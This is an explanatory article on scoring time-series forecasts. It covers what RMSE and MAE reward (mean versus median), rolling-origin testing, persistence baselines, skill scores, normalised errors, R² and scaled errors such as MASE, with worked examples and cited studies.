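# Scoring time-series forecasts with RMSE, and why plots of predicted against true curves are weak evidence of accuracy

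## Forecasts, errors and two ways of judging them

Time-series forecasting uses a quantity's earlier values to predict later ones, such as next month's sales, tomorrow's electricity demand or the pressure in a compressor an hour from now. Once the true values are known, forecasters usually judge the prediction in one of two ways. They summarize the differences between the predicted and true values in one number, very often the root-mean-square error (RMSE), or they plot the predicted curve over the true one and compare them by eye. The two methods can disagree, and either can make a poor forecast look good.

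### The forecast and its error

A time series is an ordered sequence of values of one variable at equally spaced times, according to *Definitions, Applications and Techniques*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. The even spacing is easy to take for granted. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022), a tutorial for people who come to forecasting from machine learning, cites an exchange-rate dataset on which many researchers test their models. The dataset includes only trading days, so a step is usually one day but sometimes three, and those researchers' claims about its seasons or cycle lengths are probably wrong.

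A point forecast gives a single number for each future time, while a probabilistic forecast gives a distribution of possible values. For both kinds, the forecast origin is the last time whose data the forecast may use, and the horizon is the number of steps from the origin to the time being predicted. With hourly readings, a forecast made at noon for three o'clock has a horizon of three steps.

Stating a horizon in steps can hide how far ahead a forecast reaches. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, describe the usual protocol in research on long-term forecasting, which applies fixed horizons such as 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps to a standard set of benchmark datasets. A horizon of 720 steps covers thirty days of hourly readings but nearly two years of daily ones. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, object to fixed horizons, arguing that a sensible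 horizon depends on what the forecast is for and how often readings are taken.

The error at one step is the true value minus the forecast. If a sensor reads 23 and the forecast was 20, the error is 3. Hyndman uses the same definition in *tsCV*, the manual page for a forecasting function in R. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, subtracts the true value from the forecast instead, so a forecast that is too high has a positive error. The choice doesn't affect RMSE or the mean absolute error (MAE, the average size of the errors with their signs ignored), because neither depends on the sign. But a reader needs to know which definition was used to tell from the errors whether a forecast runs high or low.

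A single forecast error is nearly worthless as evidence about a method because, as the textbook chapter points out, nobody can tell whether it came from a bad method or bad luck. Forecasters therefore collect many errors from the same method, using data they did not use to build it. A flexible enough model can reproduce the data it was built on almost perfectly, including the noise, and still be useless for forecasting new data.

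The standard remedy is to split the series in two. The forecaster fits the model to the earlier part, the training data, and withholds the later part, the test data, until the forecasts are made. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of teaching notes from Duke University, gives two reasons for withholding data: to see how accurate the predictions are, and to check whether their errors resemble those on the training data. If the test errors are much larger, the model fits the training data too closely.

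### Persistence and the random walk

The simplest forecast of all repeats the last known value. Write yₜ for the true value at the origin t and put a hat on anything predicted; then the persistence forecast for h steps ahead is

ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ, whatever the horizon h.

Forecasters also call it the naive or no-change forecast. It needs no training and almost no computing, but it can jump every time a new reading arrives. *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the demand-forecasting textbook, says this can be considered a feature ("high adaptivity") or a bug ("high variance").

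Persistence serves as a baseline, a simple forecast that a model has to beat for its score to be meaningful. *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for large pretrained forecasting models on industrial data, still includes it, along with a seasonal version that repeats the last observed season.

There is one kind of series on which persistence can't be beaten except by luck. In a random walk each value is the last one plus fresh noise:

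yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + εₜ,

where εₜ averages zero and has nothing to do with anything that came before. The series wanders, and on a chart it often seems to have trends and turning points. But, as *Simple forecasting models* explains, its past holds no information about the direction of the next move, so the best available prediction is no move at all. Stock prices and exchange rates come close to this, according to Hewamalage and colleagues, and wind speed does to a lesser extent. Artificial random walks are also handy for testing the tests. The experimenter knows in advance that no method has any real advantage over persistence, so an evaluation that finds one has a fault in it, or too little data.

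### One origin or many

A forecaster can use test data in two ways. With a fixed origin, the forecaster predicts the whole test period at once from the end of the training data. With a rolling origin, the forecaster predicts a short way ahead, takes in the next true value, moves the origin forward and predicts again.

In this invented example, an hourly temperature sensor reads 20 at hour 10, where the training data end. Both versions use persistence, and the rolling version forecasts one hour ahead each time.

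| Hour | True value | Fixed-origin forecast | Error | Rolling-origin forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23 | 20 | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| 12 | 26 | 20 | 6 | 23 | 3 |
| 13 | 24 | 20 | 4 | 26 | −2 |
| 14 | 22 | 20 | 2 | 24 | −2 |
| 15 | 18 | 20 | −2 | 22 | −4 |
| 16 | 19 | 20 | −1 | 18 | 1 |

On a chart, the fixed-origin forecast is a flat line at 20, which few people would consider a good forecast. The rolling forecast climbs to 26 and comes back down to 18, matching the shape of the true curve because it is the true curve delayed by one hour. Yet its MAE is only a sixth lower, at 2.5 instead of 3.0. Both forecasts use the same method, but forecasting one hour ahead six times is easier than forecasting up to six hours ahead once. A chart captioned "forecast and actual" could show either, so a reader can't interpret it without knowing the horizon.

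Forecasts from a rolling origin can reach several steps ahead. In *Rolling Origin*, Svetunkov (2025) uses a series of 25 observations and forecasts three steps ahead from each origin. The origin moves from observation 15 to observation 22, the last with three observations after it, which gives eight errors at each horizon. A forecaster who is short of data can instead move the origin from 17 to 24 and shorten the last forecasts, which gives eight errors at one step, seven at two steps and six at three. Both methods keep the errors sorted by horizon, so one can see how quickly the forecast gets worse as it reaches further ahead.

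Large benchmarks often move the forecast's starting point forward in larger steps. Qiao and colleagues divide each test period into back-to-back windows as long as the horizon. In their data on fine-particle pollution in Singapore, 2,208 hourly readings give 92 windows when the horizon is a day and 13 when it is a week. A curve made by joining the daily forecasts would restart from fresh data 92 times, but it would not show where.

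Forecasters use a rolling origin mainly because results from a single test period can depend on luck. A fixed origin is quicker and easier to set up, but on a single series it yields just one error for each horizon. Svetunkov notes that one outlier or sudden shift in level during the test period can then put a poor model ahead of a better one. Tashman (2000) reviewed how forecasters run such tests and concluded that rolling origins and several test periods make the results for an individual series more reliable. He also favoured recalibrating, which means refitting the model at each new origin. The alternative, updating, takes less computation because it only feeds the new readings to the model as inputs. Hewamalage and colleagues describe updating as the more common practice with machine-learning models.

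Rolling does make one mistake easier. Test data pass into the training data at every step, by design, and it takes some care to keep them from arriving early. Hewamalage and colleagues show how much this can matter with an experiment on an artificial random walk. They split the series into slower and faster components, forecast each component separately, and tested the result at 50 origins with a horizon of 20 steps. When they redid the split at each origin from the training data alone, the method's RMSE was 5.65, far worse than the 3.46 of persistence. When they split the whole series once at the start, as some published work appears to do, the slow components carried information about the future back into the past, and the RMSE fell to 3.12. The method now seemed to beat a forecast that nothing can really beat. (The improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance,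 which would not have stopped everyone from publishing it.)

### A number and a picture

After collecting errors on data that was not used to build the model, the forecaster has to decide how to judge them. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists and their collaborators, separates qualitative checks ("does it look right?") from quantitative ones ("how accurate was it?"). Accuracy here means the level of agreement between the forecast and the truth.

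The quantitative way is to reduce the list of errors to one number, the RMSE, which is the square root of the average squared error. Everyone who computes it from the same list gets the same answer. However, the RMSE does not depend on the order of the errors, so it does not show when they happened.

The usual qualitative tool is an overlay plot, which draws the predicted and true curves on the same axes. The error at each step is the vertical gap between the two lines. In principle, then, the plot contains everything that went into the RMSE and also shows the timing of the errors, but the reader has to measure and add up the gaps by eye. *Forecast verification* calls this "eyeball" method one of the oldest and best and recommends it even to people who want statistics, but warns that it is "very prone to individual, subjective biases of interpretation".

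Machine-learning research relies heavily on error scores. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto describe a field in which tables of mean squared error and MAE serve as leaderboards and a marginally lower score is enough to claim the state of the art. They ask what has improved when a model lowers its mean squared error by 0.003. In *Overlay_dx*, Ngo, Chamli and colleagues (2026) make much the same complaint about RMSE, that the difference between a score of 0.15 and one of 0.17 gives little sense of what would change in practice. Both complaints are about how hard the scores are to interpret, and a better-informed reader could partly answer them.

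Qiao and colleagues give an example that is harder to answer. On a series with distinct spikes, a forecast by TimesFM 2.5, a large pretrained forecasting model, has error scores that look favourable but misses the spike structure. Readers can see this failure in the plot but could not have learned of it from the scores. The benchmark therefore includes an interactive viewer so that users can inspect the forecasts as well as the rankings.

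Plots are less reliable when the aim is to show that a model works. Hewamalage and colleagues report that many papers evaluate a method on a handful of somewhat randomly picked series and present plots of forecasts against actual values as "proof". Selection can also affect tables of error scores. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that the choice of datasets can significantly distort how good a model seems, and that reporting on more datasets does not eliminate the problem. But a table at least gives an average over a whole test set, while a plot can be limited to a few hundred well-chosen hours.

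Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that plots are useful mostly for sanity checks and that decisions should rest mostly on error measures. Qiao and colleagues, concerned about missed spikes, want people to look at more forecasts. The two positions are closer than they sound, because plots might be good for exposing failures, as Qiao and colleagues use them, but bad for confirming success. The same doubt applies to RMSE. What can a low RMSE establish about a forecast's accuracy, what can two similar-looking curves establish, and what can neither show?

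## What RMSE measures and which forecast it rewards

For n errors, where yᵢ is a true value and ŷᵢ the forecast of it, the mean squared error (MSE) and the RMSE are:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

RMSE = √MSE

The MAE skips the squaring:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

In the temperature example, the fixed-origin forecast had errors of 3, 6, 4, 2, −2 and −1 degrees. Their squares add up to 70, so the MSE is 11.67 and the RMSE is 3.42 degrees. The rolling forecast's RMSE is 2.68 degrees, which is more than a fifth lower, while its MAE is a sixth lower. The gap is wider on RMSE mainly because of the fixed-origin forecast's error of 6, which contributes 36 of the 70.

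### What squaring does to a list of errors

Suppose one forecaster misses by 2 ten times, while another is exactly right nine times and misses by 20 once. Both have an MAE of 2. The first forecaster's RMSE is also 2, but the second's is √(400/10), or 6.32.

No ten errors with an MAE of 2 can give an RMSE outside that range. The geographers Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura gave the general limits in Eos in 2017:

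MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √n × MAE

The RMSE equals the MAE when all the errors have the same size, and it reaches the upper limit when one forecast contains all the error. The squared RMSE is always the squared MAE plus the variance of the error sizes, an identity given in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a paper on measuring the accuracy of ocean forecasts. For the forecaster with one big miss, that is 40 = 4 + 36. So an RMSE far above the MAE means that a few large errors account for much of the RMSE.

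A single value can reverse a ranking. *Error measures* has an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is flat at 11 and always misses by 1. The other follows the zigzag but is always 0.5 too low, so it has the lower MAE and RMSE. If one of the true values changes from 10 to 20 and neither forecast anticipates it, the zigzag forecast still has the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8) but now has the higher RMSE (3.35 against 3.00). The forecaster may want the 20 to count heavily if it was a real surge in demand, but it shouldn't count at all if it was a typing error.

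### Why forecasters use RMSE

RMSE is easier to interpret than MSE because it has the same units as the forecast. The MSE of a temperature forecast is in squared degrees, and taking the square root gives an error in degrees. RMSE and MSE computed over the same test points always rank models in the same order.

Squared error is also convenient to minimize. Its slope shrinks smoothly to zero as the error does, and the best parameters for a linear model can be found by solving a set of linear equations. The slope of absolute error jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Modern software handles this jump easily, so convenience is a weaker reason to use squared error than it used to be.

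A more useful property is that the MSE splits exactly into two parts:

MSE = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

The mean error, or bias, shows whether the forecast runs high or low on average, and the variance shows how widely the errors scatter around that average. For the temperature sensor, the fixed-origin forecast's MSE of 11.67 consists of 4.00 from bias and 7.67 from scatter. The rolling forecast's MSE of 7.17 consists of 0.03 from bias and 7.14 from scatter. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from getting the average level right. The rolling forecast's errors scattered almost as widely as those of the flat line, although the rolling curve looked much more lifelike on the chart.

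The theoretical case for RMSE rests on likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if a given model were true. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, sets it out for earth scientists. Assume that the errors are independent and that each comes from the same normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The density of a single error e is then

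(1 / √(2πσ²)) × exp(−e² / 2σ²)

Because the errors are independent, the density of the whole list is the product of n such terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log L = −n log σ − (n/2) log 2π − (1/2σ²) Σ eᵢ²

The model's predictions appear only in the last term, which is subtracted. The model with the highest likelihood therefore has the smallest sum of squared errors, and so the lowest RMSE.

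The same steps lead to MAE if the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal. Its density has |e| in the exponent instead of e², so the last term becomes −(1/b) Σ |eᵢ|, where b sets the width of the distribution. The model with the lowest MAE then has the highest likelihood.

Both versions need independent errors with a constant spread, but errors on real series often meet neither condition. Hodson gives the example of models that predict river flow from rainfall, whose errors typically vary in spread and depend on earlier errors. Forecast errors for a sensor that idles for hours and then spikes are unlikely to meet the conditions either.

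### The mean and the median

We can also work out which forecast a metric rewards, without assuming normal errors, by finding the point forecast with the best expected score. Even a forecaster who knows everything there is to know about a series usually can't predict the next value exactly. The best available knowledge is a predictive distribution, which a point forecast has to reduce to one number.

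Call the future value Y, its mean under the predictive distribution μ, and the forecast x. Write the error Y − x as (Y − μ) + (μ − x), then square it and take the expected value:

E(Y − x)² = E(Y − μ)² + 2(μ − x) E(Y − μ) + (μ − x)²

The middle term is zero because the mean of Y is μ. The first term is the variance of Y, which the forecast doesn't affect. The last term, (μ − x)², is smallest when x = μ, where it equals zero. Expected squared error is therefore lowest when the forecaster reports the mean. This assumes only that the variance is finite.

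The median of Y is the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error. Raising a forecast by a tiny amount increases the error by that amount if Y is below the forecast and reduces it by the same amount if Y is above. Raising it therefore lowers the expected error as long as Y is more likely to be above the forecast than below. At the median the two chances are equal, so raising the forecast further no longer reduces the expected error.

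The mean and median are equal when the distribution is symmetric but can be far apart when it is skewed. For example, if a sensor's next reading will be 10 with probability 0.7 and 30 with probability 0.3, the median is 10 and the mean is 16.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Root of expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the median) | 6.0 | 10.95 |
| 16 (the mean) | 8.4 | 9.17 |

The forecasts in both rows are based on the same knowledge of the sensor. Each scores better on one metric, and the one with the lower squared error is a value that the sensor never produces.

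Choosing a metric therefore means choosing which number the forecaster should report. Kolassa makes this point in the title of a 2020 commentary on a forecasting competition, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how badly an evaluation can go when nobody makes that choice. It simulates 100,000 days of an asset whose value is usually small but occasionally very large, with a long-run average of 1. A "statistician" knows how the simulation works and forecasts the true mean for each day. An "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05.

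| Forecaster | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing about the process and always gives the same forecast, has a slightly lower MAE than the statistician, who knows the process perfectly. This happens because the statistician forecasts the mean, while the median minimises expected MAE. In this simulation the median is always 0.455 times the mean, so a forecaster who multiplies each of the statistician's forecasts by 0.455 gets an MAE of 0.86, the lowest of all.

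Gneiting concludes that it is not meaningful to ask for "some" forecast and then score it with "some" metric. Whoever wants the forecast should either announce the metric in advance, or ask for a particular quantity, such as the mean, and use a metric that suits it. Gneiting describes a family of metrics that suit the mean, including squared error, so someone who wants means but finds squared error too sensitive to large values has alternatives.

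The choice of error measure also affects whether forecasts add up. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a commentary that builds on Kolassa's, uses two skewed series, each with a mean of 2 and a median of about 1.68. The best forecast of their total on squared error is 4, the sum of the two means, however the series are related. The best forecast on absolute error is 3.67 if the series are independent, 3.42 if they tend to rise together and 3.83 if one tends to rise as the other falls. The sum of the two medians, 3.36, is too low in all three cases. Anyone who forecasts separate meters and needs the forecasts to add up to the forecast total has a reason to prefer RMSE.

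A metric favors certain forecasts even when it is used only to compare models that are already trained. *Are you sure you're precise?* (R-bloggers, 2019) explains that a forecaster who picks the model with the lowest MAE is picking the one whose forecasts lie closest to the median, even if no model was trained on MAE.

### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

Hodson traces the debate over whether to square errors back through Gauss and Laplace to Boscovich in 1757. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that squared error was optimal for normally distributed errors, but he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often worked better in practice, where observations usually include some outliers.

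The recent debate over RMSE and MAE began in the geosciences. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE) over the root mean square error (RMSE)*, argued that a measure of average error should depend only on the average error. RMSE also depends on how unequal the errors are and, they said, on the square root of the number of errors. In their Eos article with Robeson, they added that RMSE can rise while MAE falls, and that an RMSE published on its own is nearly impossible to interpret. They wanted scientists to stop reporting RMSE as an average error, except in the rare cases where the distribution of the errors is known or can be safely assumed.

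The objection that RMSE depends on the number of errors is the weakest part of the case against it. For a given mean absolute error, the upper limit on RMSE grows with the square root of n, the number of errors, but a larger n does not in itself raise the RMSE. Repeating the same ten errors a hundred times leaves it unchanged. A longer record can raise the RMSE by including a rare large error that a shorter one missed, but the forecaster then learns something true about the model.

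Chai and Draxler (2014) replied to Willmott and Matsuura in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*. By Hodson's account, they defended RMSE as the best metric for normally distributed errors, but didn't claim that it was better in general. They recommended reporting several metrics together and favoured throwing out outliers. Hodson thinks that neither metric is inherently better and that the choice should depend on the distribution of the errors. He is sceptical about reporting both, because readers then have to decide how much weight to give each. He proposes weighting them by their likelihoods, so that one can be left out if the evidence strongly favours the other.

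Willmott and Matsuura are right that the MAE is the average size of the errors and the RMSE is not, so it is a mistake to report an RMSE of 3.42 degrees as "the forecast was off by 3.42 degrees on average." They also want researchers to compare models by MAE, but MAE is no more neutral than RMSE for that purpose. On skewed data, where the mean and median differ, a lower MAE may only mean that a forecast is nearer the median, which is why the pessimist had the lower MAE.

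Chai and Draxler's defence of RMSE still holds for normal errors, but that is where the choice between RMSE and MAE matters least. Normal and Laplace distributions are both symmetric, so the mean equals the median and both metrics favour the same forecast. RMSE still has an edge when errors are normal because it makes better use of limited data. The two metrics favour different forecasts when the predictive distribution is skewed. For awkward distributions, Hodson recommends other remedies, such as transforming the data or building a likelihood to fit them.

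That is good advice about fitting a model, but which number to report from the fitted model depends on what the forecast is for. Someone budgeting for a month's electricity needs hourly forecasts that add up to the right total, so they should forecast means, and squared error is a suitable score however far from normal the errors are. Someone who wants the smallest typical miss, and doesn't mind an occasional huge one, should forecast medians and use MAE.

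The choice of error measure may rarely matter in practice. In a large empirical study, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021) found only small discrepancies, on average, in how different measures ranked forecasting methods. This is reassuring for someone choosing a general-purpose method for a large collection of series, but less so for someone with one badly skewed series, since an average ranking can hide a reversal on a few series.

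### Training on one metric and scoring on another

The choice of error measure matters when the methods being compared are trained to forecast different quantities. Hewamalage and colleagues describe machine-learning papers that compare methods by MAE after training the proposed method on absolute error and all the others on squared error. The proposed method therefore learns to forecast something close to the median, which MAE favours, while the other methods learn to forecast something close to the mean.

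In Gneiting's simulation, the forecaster who reported medians had an MAE 11% lower than the statistician who reported means, although both had the same knowledge and their forecasts differed only by a constant factor. The simulated asset is unusually skewed, and the effect would be smaller on most series. But even a small advantage could decide the result where a marginally lower score is enough to claim the state of the art.

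Scoring the same models by RMSE would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A comparison is fair if every model is trained on the same loss, or if each model's forecast is the value expected to score best on the metric. Probabilistic forecasts make the second option easy, because one can take either the mean or the median from the same predicted distribution.

*Forecasting and loss functions*, however, argues that a single forecast has too many uses for anyone to match the training loss to the scoring measure in practice, and that there is little evidence that matching them would change how methods compare. This is a reasonable defence of a comparison in which every model has the same mismatch, but not of a comparison in which only one model was trained on the loss used for scoring.

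### How researchers choose

Squared error has long been the academic default. Gneiting reviewed the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology, and counted 208 papers that summarized forecast performance. Of these, 177 used squared error or a version of it such as RMSE, and 51 used absolute error, including some that used both. Businesses used squared error less. In the three surveys he cites from 1995 to 2007, between 6% and 10% of respondents used it, and percentage errors were the most popular choice.

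Few researchers seem to explain their choice of metric. In *Metrics that matter*, Wagener, Knoben and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 hydrological modelling studies and found that most gave little or no reason for the metric they used to fit their models. Those that gave one mainly cited the metric's general reputation, its wide use or comparability with earlier work. The review was informal and drew on the team's own library, so it can't establish a rate for the whole field. Its findings agree with those of Jackson and colleagues (2019), who reviewed more than 60 metrics and concluded that hydrologists mostly choose familiar ones.

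Wagener and colleagues then measured how much the choice of metric matters. They fitted 47 river-flow models to each of ten catchments, using eight metrics and five random starting points, for a total of 18,800 runs. They checked how well the fitted models reproduced 15 features of the flow, such as the size of high flows and the share of rainfall that reaches the river. The choice of metric made a clear difference for eight of the 15, meaning that at least 40% of the 28 pairwise comparisons between metrics were statistically significant. For those eight features, the choice of metric typically affected the error more than the choice of model did.

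None of the eight metrics was best at everything. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is a rescaled MSE, so on any one river it ranks models exactly as RMSE does. Models fitted with it usually underestimated the size and frequency of high flows and how abruptly the river's flow changed. Models fitted with the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which scores average level, variability and correlation separately, simulated high flows best but had considerable weaknesses on low flows. Ten catchments is a small sample, but the team chose them to cover very different climates, and the metrics ranked similarly when it tested the models on other years. Wagener and colleagues want modellers to state the trade-offs they are accepting, such as less accurate low flows in return for more accurate high ones.

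## Why an RMSE means little without a scale and a baseline

A model that forecasts temperature with an RMSE of 0.5°C might be excellent or useless. Half a degree is a small error outdoors, where the temperature can move by several degrees in an hour, but a large one in a cold store, where it hardly changes all day. The RMSE also depends on the units, so the same forecasts have an RMSE of 0.9 degrees in Fahrenheit.

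Hewamalage and colleagues give a similar example with MAE. An error of 10 is presumably quite good on a series that averages 1,000 and very bad on one that averages 1. But a reader also needs to know how hard the values are to predict. If the series that averages 1,000 rarely moves by more than 2 between readings, an error of 10 in a one-step-ahead forecast is terrible, because repeating the last reading would do far better.

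### Skill against a baseline

The skill score compares a model's squared error with a baseline's on the same test data:

skill = 1 − (MSE of the model / MSE of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the baseline has a skill of 0, and there is no lower limit. If persistence has an RMSE of 0.4 degrees and the model has an RMSE of 0.5, the model's skill is 1 − (0.5/0.4)² = −0.56. Its mean squared error is 56% higher than that of persistence, which needs no model. On a more changeable series, where persistence had an RMSE of 1.0 degrees, the same model RMSE of 0.5 would give a skill of 0.75.

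Some economists use the ratio without squaring it. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, describe Theil's U2, which divides a model's RMSE by the RMSE of persistence. The temperature model has a U2 of 1.25. Squaring the ratio can make the same result look better or worse. For example, a model whose RMSE is 10% below the baseline's has a skill of 0.19. Theil's measure was never widely used outside economics. In a 1982 survey of 145 forecasting experts, only 2% preferred it. RMSE was the most popular choice among practitioners and was even more popular among academics.

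The model and the baseline have to forecast from the same origins and over the same horizons. In the hourly temperature example, the rolling persistence forecast had an MSE of 7.17 and the fixed-origin one had 11.67. Scoring the first against the second gives a skill of 0.39, even though both are persistence forecasts and the first does better only because it uses more recent data.

### When a few series decide the total

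When an evaluation pools the squared errors from many series and takes the root of their mean, the overall score depends on each series' units. Suppose a pressure sensor's forecasts always miss by 50 kilopascals and a temperature sensor's always miss by 0.5 degrees, with equally many readings from each. The pooled RMSE is 35.36. Perfect temperature forecasts would leave it at 35.36, while a 1% improvement in the pressure forecasts would lower it to 35.00. With pressure recorded in bars, its error would be 0.5 and the two sensors would count equally.

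This happened in the M-competition of 1982, a contest of forecasting methods that used 1,001 series. The economist Arnold Zellner argued that a Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. But Armstrong and Collopy recount that Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings.

Armstrong and Collopy then tested how much each metric's ranking of forecasting methods depends on which series are sampled. They drew five sets of 18 annual series from the same competition, ranked 11 methods on each set, and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They did the same with five sets of about 20 quarterly series and 13 methods. The correlation averaged 0.20 for RMSE, 0.50 for the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), and 0.70 for a count of how often each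 method beat persistence. For forecasts eight quarters ahead, the correlation for RMSE was −0.13. They estimated that for annual forecasts one year ahead, RMSE would need 170 series to be as reliable as the count was with 18.

A count of wins is stable partly because it ignores the size of the errors, so a method can come out ahead by being slightly better most of the time and far worse on the rest. Pooling can also be reasonable. A utility that forecasts several meters in kilowatt-hours, and pays the same for each kilowatt-hour of error, has good reason to let the largest meters dominate the score. Pooling becomes a problem when the series have different units, or when someone uses the pooled score to claim that a method is better in general.

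### Dividing by the mean or the range

The simplest way to remove the units is to divide the RMSE by the average size of the true values:

NRMSE = RMSE / ((1/n) Σ |yᵢ|)

Other authors divide the RMSE by the range, the largest true value minus the smallest. Both versions are called normalised RMSE, so a figure of 5% is hard to interpret until the reader knows which one it is.

Dividing the RMSE by the mean only makes sense if zero means "none" of the quantity. An RMSE of 0.5 degrees is 5% of an average temperature of 10 °C. In kelvins the average is 283, and the same error is less than 0.2%. If the average is close to zero, as it can be for winter temperatures in Celsius or for a sensor that is mostly idle, the ratio becomes enormous. Hewamalage and colleagues add that the mean is a poor scale for a series with a strong trend, because recent values may be far from it.

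Moving the zero point doesn't change the range, but the range depends on just two readings. If the range is calculated from the whole record, one faulty value can stretch it from 10 degrees to 100 and shrink the normalised error from 5% to 0.5%. Longer records also tend to have wider ranges, which makes the same model look better.

Normalising an RMSE does not add a baseline, so a low value may only mean that the series was easy to forecast. Large series can also still dominate the score. In one common version, the forecaster computes a single RMSE across all the series and divides it by the overall mean of their values, which removes the units but does not change each series' relative influence.

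### R² and the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency

R², the coefficient of determination, does include a baseline:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean of the true values in the test period, so R² is the skill score against a constant forecast of that mean. Hydrologists call the same formula the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. Some machine-learning papers instead report the root relative squared error, which is √(1 − R²).

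The test mean is a strange baseline because nobody knows it until the test period is over. It can be hard to beat when the test period is short and the series stays near one level. The six true temperatures in the hourly example average 22 degrees, and their squared distances from 22 add up to 46. The squared errors add up to 70 for the fixed-origin forecast, an R² of −0.52, and to 43 for the rolling forecast, an R² of 0.07.

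Over a longer period with a trend or a strong season, the test mean is very easy to beat. Suppose the model with an RMSE of 0.5 degrees runs for a year in which the temperature has a standard deviation of 8 degrees. Its R² is 1 − 0.25/64, or 0.996, but persistence, with its RMSE of 0.4, has an R² of 0.9975. The model's skill score relative to persistence is still −0.56. R² can also come close to 1 on a random walk, even though the changes are unpredictable.

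Some authors instead use the name R² for the squared correlation between the forecasts and the true values, which ignores any constant error. Forecasts that are always exactly 5 degrees too high have a squared correlation of 1, but their R² by the formula above can be negative.

### MASE and RMSSE

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed measuring errors against the series' own typical movement. Their mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is

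MASE = MAE / ((1/(T − 1)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋₁|)

The MAE comes from the test data, while the sum runs over the T training readings, starting from the second. The denominator is therefore the MAE of one-step persistence forecasts on the training data. A MASE of 2 means the test errors are, on average, twice that size. For seasonal data, forecasters often replace yₜ₋₁ with the value one season earlier.

Hyndman and Koehler wanted a metric that wouldn't divide by zero on ordinary data. They tried the usual metrics on three real series, including Disney's monthly stock returns and the monthly sales of a lubricant. Percentage errors are infinite or undefined when the true value is zero, and errors relative to persistence have the same problem when two readings in a row are equal. Of the scale-free metrics they tried, only MASE gave usable values for all three series. Its denominator is zero only if the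 training data never change.

MASE divides a model's MAE on the test data by the MAE of one-step persistence forecasts on the training data. A value below 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model beat persistence on the test data, though people often read it that way. Suppose the temperature in the hourly example had changed by an average of 1.5 degrees an hour in the training data. The fixed-origin persistence forecast, with its MAE of 3.0, would have a MASE of 2.0 despite being persistence itself, because it reached up to six hours ahead and the temperature was changing faster than usual. To find out whether a model beat persistence, one has to score persistence on the test data too.

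The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) applies the same idea to squared errors:

RMSSE = √(MSE / ((1/(T − 1)) Σ (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)²))

The organisers of the M5 retail sales forecasting competition used RMSSE. Like RMSE, it favours forecasts of the mean, whereas MASE favours the median. But a single large jump in the training data inflates RMSSE's denominator and makes every model look better on that series. Both metrics also mislead if the series starts behaving differently, because the typical movement in the training data no longer describes the forecast period.

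Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, object to the way MASE combines series. If a model halves the baseline's error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which makes the model look worse than the baseline. Swapping the model and the baseline gives 1.25 again, so each looks worse than the other. Davydenko and Fildes also point out that a short training series can have a very small denominator by chance, and one huge ratio can then dominate the average.

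They recommend computing the ratio rᵢ of the model's MAE to the baseline's on the test data for each series i, and then taking a geometric mean, weighted by the number of forecasts nᵢ:

AvgRelMAE = exp(Σ nᵢ ln rᵢ / Σ nᵢ)

With ratios of 0.5 and 2 and equal weights, the result is 1.

Davydenko and Fildes compared error measures on 412 product series from a consumer-goods manufacturer whose experts had adjusted the forecasts from a statistical program. By their own measure, a geometric mean, the adjustments reduced the MAE by 10% on average. MASE also improved, from 0.96 to 0.90, but MAPE rose from 48% to 57%. MASE and the geometric mean conflicted only on upward adjustments, where MASE stayed at 0.97 while the geometric mean showed a 4% improvement. These data are therefore much stronger evidence against percentage errors than against MASE.

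The averaging problem also matters less when comparing two models. Both have the same denominator on each series, so the one with the lower MASE has the lower average scaled error. The bias appears when someone treats a MASE of 1 as the line between beating the baseline and losing to it. The geometric mean has a different drawback, which Armstrong and Collopy had noted about relative errors in general. It counts a cut in error from 40 to 20 the same as a cut from 10 to 5, although the first may be worth far more money.

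*A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) defends MASE because it works with the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard check of whether two forecasts are equally accurate. Scaling divides every error within a series by the same constant, so it doesn't distort the test. In Franses's simulations, the test worked as it should with squared, absolute and scaled errors, but not with percentage errors or errors relative to persistence. This is a good reason to prefer MASE to metrics based on the last two, but it doesn't address the objection about averaging across series.

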